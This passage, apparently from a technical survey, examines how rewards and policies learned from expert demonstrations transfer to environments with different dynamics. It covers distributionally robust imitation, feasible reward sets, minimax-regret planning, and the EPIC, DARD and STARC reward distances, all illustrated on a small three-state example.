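where L measures the difference between the learner's actions and the expert's, and s comes from the states that the expert's policy would visit under the law P̃. The maximum is over all laws close to the source law. This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst probability distribution in a set.

The learner can't sample from the other dynamics, so BE-DROIL reweights the demonstrated transitions. A balance equation restricts the weights to distributions that the expert's policy could produce under some dynamics. An earlier method, DRBC, lacks this restriction, so it also accounts for distributions that could never occur.

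The objective measures how accurately the learner copies the expert. Perfect copying makes L 0 under every P̃, so the expert's old policy is always a solution. Robustness only affects which mistakes the learner makes when it can't copy perfectly. This helps if a change in the dynamics pushes the agent into states that were rare in the demonstrations, but not if the change makes a different action best. On the wet floor, a perfectly trained BE-DROIL policy would still take the short path.

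Agrawal and colleagues tested BE-DROIL on four simulated bodies under changes in gravity, stiffness, damping and motor range, with 100 runs per score. It lost less performance than DRBC and plain copying on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, but did worse than DRBC on Half-Cheetah when damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned BE-DROIL only on Ant, whereas DRBC had separate settings for each body, and they report that small changes to the learning rate and set size largely closed the gap. Choosing the set size is therefore as much of a problem for BE-DROIL as choosing p is for Viano and colleagues' method.

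Two related methods add a controller that corrects for disturbances while the system is running. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines an imitation method that limits the effect of the policy's errors with an adaptive controller that handles disturbances and errors in the model. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds safety constraints and demonstrates the approach on a simulated or modelled drone task with unsafe regions. Both produce control policies, and none of the distributionally robust methods above returns a reward.

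### Robustness and caution

A designer who already has a reward can make the planner robust instead. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the planner maximises the worst-case expected return over all transition laws within a distance ε of a reference model. The "robustness budget" ε plays the same role as p. The reward stays reusable, and only the planner depends on how much the dynamics may vary. But robustness to the dynamics doesn't correct a wrong reward. If the reward is the expert's log-policy, for example, a robust planner still copies the expert.

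Robustness also reduces the robot's reward when it leads the robot to avoid a risk that isn't there. Suppose the robot plans on the dry floor with the true reward, but assumes that an opponent may make it step off the short path with probability p. The short path is then worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is less than 8 once p exceeds about 1.8 per cent. With p = 0.1, the robot takes the long route, which earns 2 less than the short path if the floor is dry. If the floor is wet and the robot slips one time in ten, the long route earns 9 more on average.

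A robust planner can perform better when it has information about which dynamics are likely. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) tested this with an agent that had a known objective and had to leave a maze in which it sometimes jumped to another spot. The probability of a jump was usually near 10 or 20 per cent, but the ordinary robust planner assumed 30 per cent and the worst possible landing spot. Over 3,000 runs, a planner that also used information about which probabilities were likely did better for almost every mixture of the 10 and 20 per cent cases.

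A learner can also stop when it is no longer confident that it can imitate the expert. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the learner demonstrations from the source environment and trajectories from the target that don't include the expert's actions. Because the learner may stop partway through a task, the guarantees don't assume that the new dynamics are close to the old ones, and the method doesn't require an estimate of the size of the change. But the learner may leave the task unfinished, which is acceptable for a robot that can safely wait for a person but not for a car in moving traffic.

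## Planning when many rewards remain possible

The robust planners above allow for uncertain dynamics, but each optimises a single reward, which is often just as uncertain. A designer can keep the whole feasible reward set, rather than one reward that explains the expert, and look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever member is the true reward.

### What the set contains

For an expert who never takes second-best actions, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe this set with the discounted version of the formula that Zhao and colleagues use for episodes of fixed length:

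r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a)

As before, V can be any function of the state, and it is the expert's value function under r. The penalty A applies only to actions the expert avoids, and it is the loss from taking such an action once and then following the expert.

In the three-state example, a perfect expert always takes L. The true reward comes from V = 9 in S, 10 in G and 0 in D, with a penalty of 9 for R. Setting V to 0 everywhere and the penalty to 1 gives a reward of −1 for R and 0 for everything else, which only encodes the expert's policy. Setting the penalty to 0 as well makes the reward zero everywhere. All three rewards are perfectly consistent with the expert's behavior.

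### Estimating the set from data

A learner usually has only estimates of P and of the expert's policy, so the set of feasible rewards it computes is slightly wrong. To find the size of the error, Metelli and colleagues in 2021 took a feasible reward r, with its V and A, and built a second reward from the same V and the estimated law P̂, dropping the penalty wherever the learner believes that the expert takes the action. This second reward belongs to the estimated set. Errors in P̂ shift it by γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′), the same term that a wrongly modelled law produced earlier, and wrongly attributing an action to the expert adds a difference of A(s,a). For example, if the learner thinks that L leads to G only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise to D, the reward for L shifts by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9.

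Every feasible reward has a nearby reward in the estimated set. Every reward in the estimated set must also be near a feasible one, because otherwise an estimated set that contained every possible reward would count as perfect. This second condition is harder to meet if the expert mixes several equally good actions, because the learner then has to identify all of them, whereas one per state is enough for the first condition.

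The Hausdorff distance combines both directions. It finds the reward in either set whose nearest neighbour in the other set is farthest away, and reports how far away that neighbour is. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound this distance for episodes of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1:

distance ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of an error score multiplied by the number of steps left. The score is the total absolute error in the action's transition probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert takes that action. As the estimates improve, ρ goes to 0 and the two sets converge.

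The distance can never exceed 1, because the all-zero reward belongs to both sets and every other reward is within 1 of it. The bound is therefore informative only when ρ is below 1. In a 20-step task, this requires the learner to correctly identify the expert's actions in every state and to have a total error below 5 per cent in the transition probabilities at the first step.

How much data does this take? Suppose the learner can query a simulator about any state and action, and already knows the expert's policy. To get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, every algorithm needs, on some problems, a number of queries of at least the order of

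H² |S| |A| ( |S| + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

if the dynamics are the same at every step. If they can change from step to step, H³ replaces H². Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The constants are another matter. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 700,000 queries and the upper bound about 155 billion.

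The learner spends most of its effort on actions that the expert never takes. In the construction used to prove the lower bound, one of these actions leads to a particular state slightly more often than the others. A reward that favours this state must penalise that action to keep the expert's choice optimal, so the learner has to identify the action.

The extra factor of |S| comes from requiring accuracy for every reward in the set. The 2021 analysis compares only one chosen reward from each set, and the number of queries uniform sampling needs then grows linearly with the number of states. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter measure than the Hausdorff distance, comparing the two rewards that the same V and A produce under the true and estimated problems.

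### A strong assumption about the target

In their 2021 paper on transferable rewards, Metelli and colleagues analyze transfer under the assumption that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target, for the policy the expert would follow there. They think this assumption is unavoidable in their setting, because a perfect expert shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

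The assumption is so strong that it removes the reason for learning a reward. The feasible set always contains a reward that only restates the expert's policy, such as −1 for actions the expert avoids and 0 for the rest. If this reward is also feasible in the target environment, the expert would take the same actions there, so copying a deterministic expert's policy would work just as well as learning a reward. The assumption fails when L and R swap destinations.

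Where it does hold, only estimation errors remain, and the loss in the target is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in Q⋆. That error depends only on mistakes in the reward along the paths of the policies optimal for the true and estimated rewards. Metelli and colleagues' TRAVEL algorithm adapts its sampling to the problem instead of sampling uniformly.

### Maximin value and minimax regret

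Without the assumption, rewards in the feasible set can have different optimal policies in the target environment, so the planner needs a rule for choosing between them. Maximin value selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set, while minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

To compare the two rules on the three-state example, let all rewards lie between −1 and 1. As before, let y be the immediate reward of L minus that of R, and let x be the discounted value of G minus that of D, which is 9 times their difference in reward per step. Then y lies between −2 and 2, and x between −18 and 18. The expert takes L in the source, so x + y ≥ 0. In the target, the two actions swap destinations, so R is better than L by x − y.

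L and R have the same worst-case value, so maximin value gives no reason to prefer either. A reward of −1 for everything is feasible because it makes all policies equally good. Under it, every policy scores −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the lowest possible score.

Minimax regret can be used to choose between L and R. The regret of R is y − x when this is positive. It is largest when y = 2, and since x + y ≥ 0, x is then at least −2, so the regret is at most 2 − (−2) = 4. The regret of L is x − y when this is positive, and it can reach 18 − (−2) = 20, so R is the safer choice.

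The planner can do better still by choosing at random. If it takes R with probability q, its regret is at most 4q under rewards that favour L and 20(1 − q) under rewards that favour R. These bounds are equal at q = 5/6, where the worst-case regret is 10/3.

With state-only rewards, L and R always have the same immediate reward, so y = 0 and x ≥ 0. R is then at least as good as L under every feasible reward, so it has no regret.

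| Choice in the target | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret, state-action rewards | Worst-case regret, state-only rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −10 | 20 | 18 |
| R | −10 | 4 | 0 |
| R with probability 5/6 | −10 | 10/3 | 3 |

In the state-only case, R is never worse than L, but maximin value still doesn't distinguish them. A reward of −1 in every state is also state-only, and it gives R and L the same worst-case value.

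R has the lower worst-case regret because the agent collects the immediate reward for L or R once but the reward for G or D at every later step. A short horizon removes this advantage. With γ = 0.5, both L and R have a worst-case regret of 4.

If the expert were noisy, with α = 1, we could calculate from its log-odds that x + y is exactly 9. Since y is at most 2, x would be at least 7, and R would be better than L by at least 5 under every feasible reward. This conclusion depends on the limits on the reward, because without them y could be 9 and x could be 0.

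### Earlier uses of worst-case planning

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to planning with imprecise rewards in a series of papers that began in 2009. Their setting has no expert, and the program starts with only a range for each reward. The user answers questions about the reward until the remaining worst-case regret is small enough. To find the best policy, the program keeps a list of rewards and computes the policy with the lowest worst-case regret on that list. It then searches all the possible rewards for the one under which this policy has the highest regret, adds it to the list and repeats.

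*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a designer's hand-written reward. The designer wrote it for particular training environments, so it is good evidence about the true reward there but weak evidence in situations the designer never considered. The method infers a probability distribution over true rewards, draws a sample from it, and plans for the worst reward in the sample. In one example, a designer writes a reward for maps that contain only grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The sampled rewards assign different values to lava, so a robot that plans for the worst of them goes around the lava.

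This kind of planner must first put the sampled rewards on a common scale. Otherwise a reward that is low everywhere will determine the worst case for every policy, as the reward of −1 does above.

### Robust reward learning and Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case approach into a general framework. The designer specifies the feedback, which determines the feasible set, and the application, which determines the loss from a wrong choice. The method selects the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. When the application is planning under new dynamics, the loss is the regret after transfer, so the method is minimax regret. They plan for the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over the rewards.

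The loss that remains is called the uninformativeness of the feedback. In the three-state example it is 10/3. If this loss is too large for the task, the designer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), an earlier version of the work, requires the method to return a single reward. The best reward for a given purpose may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose someone who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. The safest guess for their speed on a day with time to spare is 75 km/h, which neither explanation predicts. Different purposes generally need different rewards, so a designer with several target environments may have to compute a separate robust reward for each.

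Returning a reward can also increase worst-case regret. In the three-state example, a planner that optimises a single reward without an entropy bonus takes L, takes R or is indifferent. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 4, while a policy that randomises can guarantee regret of at most 10/3.

Computing the minimax regret policy is difficult in larger problems. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, and maximising a convex function over a large set can require comparing many local maxima. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. This difference is linear in the reward and the feasible set is convex, so Rob-ReL can find the largest difference M and the smallest difference m with standard subgradient steps. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most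 (M − m)/2.

In the three-state example, R is better than L by between −4 and 20 under the swapped dynamics, so the same calculation gives an estimate of 8 with an error of at most 12. With only two policies, these limits also determine the minimax regret mixture. A larger environment has too many policies to compare in pairs.

Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts and comparisons between trajectories or policies. This feedback can come from environments whose dynamics differ from those of the target environment, where the user wants to compare two policies. With enough data, Rob-ReL's loss exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and the data needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Rob-ReL also needs trajectories of both policies in the target environment, which is a drawback if one of them is dangerous.

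The guarantee also requires that some reward satisfy every constraint with a margin ξ. No reward can make an expert better than optimal, so the designer has to allow each expert a shortfall from optimal of at least ξ. A smaller allowance makes the feasible set smaller but requires more data, in proportion to 1/ξ².

In the small illustrative experiment, a simulated user, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL must estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, and the true answer is 0.39. From one demonstration and five comparisons, it finds that the answer lies between −0.62 and 1.02 and reports 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both signs, the feedback doesn't establish which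 policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment does not test how it performs with limited data.

### Reward compatibility

Estimating the feasible set becomes impractical when there are many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that the learner may have to observe the expert in every state, even when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In their example, each episode has a single decision, and the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second, whatever the state. An expert who always takes the first action is consistent with any θ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 remains, so a learner that hasn't observed the expert in that state can't tell which set is right.

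They propose to replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how badly the expert does under a candidate reward:

J_P(best policy for r) − J_P(π_E), both scored with r

The feasible set consists of the rewards under which the expert's loss, the best achievable reward minus the reward the expert gets, is 0. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is not feasible, but the expert loses only 0.01 under it. A reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for the others is much less compatible with the expert's choice, since the expert loses 1.

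The CATY-IRL algorithm checks whether the expert's loss under a given reward, which is the gap between the best possible score and the expert's score, is below a threshold Δ. It first explores the environment without any reward and records what happens. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the best possible score from this record and the expert's score from the demonstrations. In environments whose dynamics and rewards are linear in d known features, the amount of exploration it needs depends on d and not on the number of states. The algorithm may misclassify rewards whose loss is close to Δ. The user can lower the threshold it applies to avoid accepting bad rewards, or raise it to avoid rejecting good ones.

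A positive threshold enlarges the set of rewards the planner must guard against. In the three-state example, accepting rewards under which the expert loses up to Δ raises the worst-case regret of R from 4 to 4 + Δ, or from 0 to Δ with state-only rewards. The increase can be larger, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. There the expert loses only 0.18 under the reversed reward, so a threshold of 0.2 admits it, even though it can lead to a loss of 9 elsewhere.

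Compatibility also doesn't determine how a reward ranks the options that the expert rejected. Lazzati and colleagues point out that swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves the expert's loss at 0.01. If the muffins run out, cake is the best choice under one of these two equally compatible rewards and soup is the best choice under the other.

### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

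A policy that guards against every feasible reward may give up a lot to protect against rewards that nobody considers likely. In the three-state example, the worst case for R requires a strange reward in which taking L is worth 1 in itself, taking R is worth −1, and D is better than G by just enough to make the expert indifferent in the source.

The limits on the reward also determine how cautious the planner is. In the charging-station example, suppose arriving is worth 10 by the short path and 8 by the long route, and a fall could be worth anything from −100 to 10. If the robot slips one time in ten on the short path, that path has an expected value between −1 and 10, and maximin value selects the long route. That seems reasonable, and the robot gives up only 1 in expected reward if a fall turns out to be worth 0. But if the designer sets the lower limit at −1,000,000, the robot avoids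 the short path even when it slips once in 100,000 attempts. The demonstrations don't determine this limit, so the designer has to justify it in some other way.

One response is to allow fewer rewards, as in the state-only case, where R has no regret. But the smaller class must contain the true reward, and the example with probabilities near one half showed that a tiny error in P̂ can reverse an inferred state-only reward. Metelli and colleagues show that even an arbitrarily small error of this kind can put the estimated set at the largest possible Hausdorff distance from the true one. If rewards are unrestricted, a slight change in the action's immediate reward can compensate for such an error. Requiring the same reward at every time step, or a minimum gap between the best action and the others, causes similar jumps in the estimated set. With a minimum gap, the set can even be empty.

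The planner can also average over the set of feasible rewards. A policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards, so a planner that maximises the average score only needs the average reward. If all feasible rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely in the three-state example, R scores about 5.9 higher than L on average, and L scores higher under only about 7 per cent of the rewards.

But "equally likely" depends on how the designer describes the set. Suppose the designer instead draws V for each state uniformly between −10 and 10 and the penalty for R uniformly between 0 and 10. The average reward is then −5 for R and 0 for everything else. This reward again copies the expert's policy, so the planner takes L. The two distributions lead to opposite actions, and neither comes from the data.

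A designer can also compromise between the average and the worst case. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik, maximises a mixture of a policy's average score over all the possible rewards and its average score over the worst few per cent of them. A single extreme reward matters less than it would in pure worst-case planning, but the method still requires a probability distribution over rewards.

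More informative demonstrations would reduce the need for caution. In the three-state example, the designer could observe the expert in an environment where L and R both lead to G. If the expert uses both actions there, their immediate rewards must be equal, and R has no regret under the swapped dynamics, even with state-action rewards. Villin and colleagues' active method looks for such environments, but it relies on a noisy expert.

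## Checking a learned reward before it is reused

The most direct check on a learned reward is to train a policy on it in the target environment and score that policy with the true reward, as the simulated transfer tests did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and criticises it because training takes a lot of compute, a low score may result from poor policy optimisation rather than a bad reward, and a high score is weak evidence about other environments. In the paper's example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A is unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

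Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one would avoid training a policy. Researchers have proposed several distance measures that remove shaping from both rewards, put them on a common scale and compare them.

### EPIC: a distance without a transition law

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), starts by replacing each reward r with

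C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[ γ r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S,A,S′) ]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent. If r contains shaping with a potential Φ, the reward for every transition out of s includes −Φ(s). The average of r(s,A,S′) also includes −Φ(s), so subtracting this average removes Φ(s). The term with s′ removes Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

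The user then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

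regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖₂ the size of the true reward. K measures coverage. Whenever the optimal policy for r or r̂ makes a transition, K times that transition's share of the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that the policy makes it at that time.

The distance doesn't depend on a transition law, so one measurement applies to every target environment. With full coverage, a distance of 0 guarantees zero regret in all of them. The target affects the bound only through K. If the sample comes from the source environment and the target allows a transition that never happens in the source, there may be no finite K that satisfies the condition, and the bound guarantees nothing. Covering all transitions equally solves this, but K can be as large as |S|²|A|, or 40,000 with 100 states and 4 actions. In the three-state example, this limit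 is 18. With K = 18 and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below the largest possible loss of 9 only if the distance is below about 0.005.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze with a moved wall. They compared the true reward with rewards from four learning methods and with Mirage, a reward they designed to seem close to the true one under EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except at a spot behind the wall, where its value is higher than at the goal. They drew the coverage sample either from random actions or from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

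| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return in the training maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
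| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Rewards with a small EPIC distance gave good policies in both mazes, except for Mirage under random coverage, because random movement rarely reaches the spot behind the wall. But the test can't show whether EPIC detects failed transfer, because every reward that failed with the moved wall had already failed in the training maze. One of these was AIRL's state-only reward, although Fu and colleagues had reported successful transfer with such a reward in a similar maze.

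Gleave and colleagues wrote two rewards for a small grid world, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips. If it may slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour. A rollout on the non-slippery grid would show no difference between the rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

### DARD: only plausible transitions

Computing EPIC requires the learned reward's value on transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a home robot jumping across a room. A neural network's output for such a transition is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a transition model to choose the next states. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), converts each reward to

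r(s,a,s′) + E[ γ r(s′,A,S″) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S′,A,S″) ]

where the model predicts S′ from s and A, and S″ from s′ and A. The last term can still pair two states that don't follow each other, but they are usually close together. The comparison is the same as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. One of their rewards matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and was random noise on all others. On the ball task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. A policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

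For the robot arm, they also compared two learned rewards. The DARD distances below use transitions from random actions.

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD ranks the two rewards correctly and EPIC doesn't. But a difference of 0.014 in DARD corresponds to losing more than half the return, so DARD is more useful for ranking rewards than for estimating regret.

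These policies were trained in the same environments that supplied the transition data, so the results don't test transfer. Wulfe and colleagues justify DARD for settings where the dynamics change little between learning and use. A designer can instead put the target dynamics into DARD's dynamics model, which brings back the problem of evaluating the learned reward outside its training data. This is an advantage for transfer, because the planner will use the reward's values on the newly possible transitions, so errors there should count.

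The model also has to predict the events that affect the reward. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. With that model, two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions may seem equivalent. DARD also did poorly in the original maze, where a single step hardly changes the reward and small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison.

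### STARC: the same ranking of policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove S′-redistribution, which EPIC leaves in place. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. One version starts by choosing any fixed policy π, such as random actions, and computing

c(r)(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V_π(s′) ] − V_π(s)

The converted reward is the advantage of taking action a once and then following π. The user divides each of the two converted rewards by its size, for example the square root of its summed squares, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate halved this distance to put it between 0 and 1 when they studied misspecification.

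A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way under the given dynamics. In the three-state example under P, the true reward converts to 4.5 for L and −4.5 for R, and 0 in G and D. The expert's advantage function converts to the same numbers, so the distance is 0. Under P′, where the two actions swap destinations, the true reward converts to −4.5 for L and 4.5 for R. The advantage function still converts to 4.5 for L and −4.5 for R, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

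The table compares three learned rewards with the true one. The EPIC column weights all 18 combinations of state, action and next state equally. DARD gives the same values as STARC here.

| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC under P | STARC under P′ | Regret under P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, shaped on the actual next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage function | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| True reward, but 20 for moving from S to D by L | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

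Every reward that fits a noisy expert differs from the true one only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so its STARC distance from the true reward is always 0 under the source dynamics P. This distance therefore can't show whether the reward will transfer. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance under the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated, which requires only samples from that environment and the value function of one fixed policy.

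They also prove two regret bounds. Suppose r̂ scores π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U (max J − min J) d

where d is the STARC distance, J is the true score and U is a constant that depends on the environment. Conversely, some pair of policies that r̂ ranks this way loses at least L (max J − min J) d, for another constant L. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs show that U and L exist but don't calculate them, so a distance of, say, 0.1 doesn't translate into a specific loss.

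In tests on random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. They computed the distances and the regret with the same dynamics.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in a continuous environment. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise, which always adds to the distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, but a user could not have told from the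 score alone that the shaped copy was harmless.

### Can a distance predict transfer?

EPIC is most useful when the designer doesn't know the target environment. A small EPIC distance, measured with broad coverage, limits regret under any dynamics, which no other distance described here does. A large distance is weaker evidence that a reward will fail. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent at random whatever action it takes. Regret there is always zero, so a distance that ignores the dynamics can't show that a reward will fail.

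Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward rather than the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose two rewards in the three-state example are r and −r, except that both assign 1,000 to moving from S to D by L. That move never happens under P, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite order. Their EPIC distance is only about 0.002 because the shared value of 1,000 dominates the correlation.

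If the target is known, STARC under P′ is the better measure. With several possible targets, the designer has to compute it for each one and take the largest value. STARC can still raise false alarms because it counts errors in the ranking of bad policies, while a planner only needs the best policy. For example, the reward that ranks C above B causes no regret as long as A is reachable.

Sampling is a problem for all of these measures. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that EPIC falls short in practice when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions. Demonstrations from a single environment usually have this limited coverage.

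*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories, because training policies would take too many resources in the long tasks it studies. Comparing rankings covers more than the behaviour of one trained policy, but it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. In the charging-station example, the learned reward that assigns 0 to a fall ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet it causes the largest possible regret under the wet-floor dynamics, where the STARC distance is 1.

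### Checks without the true reward

Like regret, all of these distances require the true reward, so they are mainly useful for benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting a limited number of true reward values once, for instance from human labellers, and fitting a proxy reward to them. By the triangle inequality, the distance from r̂ to r is at most the distance from r̂ to the proxy plus the distance from the proxy to r, so the user still has to know how good the proxy is. Wulfe and colleagues propose a similar check that compares IRL algorithms with a reward learned from a small set of hand-labelled demonstrations.

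To check a reward for transfer, the labels should include transitions that are possible only in the target environment. In the three-state example, the advantage function differs from the true reward only by shaping on the transitions that occur under P, so even labels for all of them can't reveal its flaw. The flaw shows up as soon as transitions that occur under P′ are labeled.

The designer can also train a policy on r̂ in a simulation of the target environment and have a person judge trial rollouts. The person has to see enough runs to notice rare accidents. On the wet floor, a robot on the short path arrives safely nine times out of ten, so a single successful run would be misleading. It is more useful to ask the person whether the shorter path is worth one fall in ten attempts, since the learned reward is wrong about this trade-off. A trial in the real environment would also catch errors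 in the simulator, but it could damage the robot.

The designer can also compare several learned rewards without knowing the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or data sets by distance, and expect larger groups to be more likely correct because several methods reached a similar answer. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a flaw. For example, if five algorithms all return the expert's log-policy, their rewards will match exactly but fail when L and R swap destinations.

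Disagreement between learned rewards is more informative than agreement. If two rewards explain the expert's behavior equally well but have a large STARC distance under P′, the demonstrations don't settle how to rank policies in the target environment. The designer can then train a policy on each reward and check whether the robot behaves differently. In the three-state example, the advantage function leads to L and the state-only reward leads to R, so a person only has to say whether G or D is the better state to end up in.
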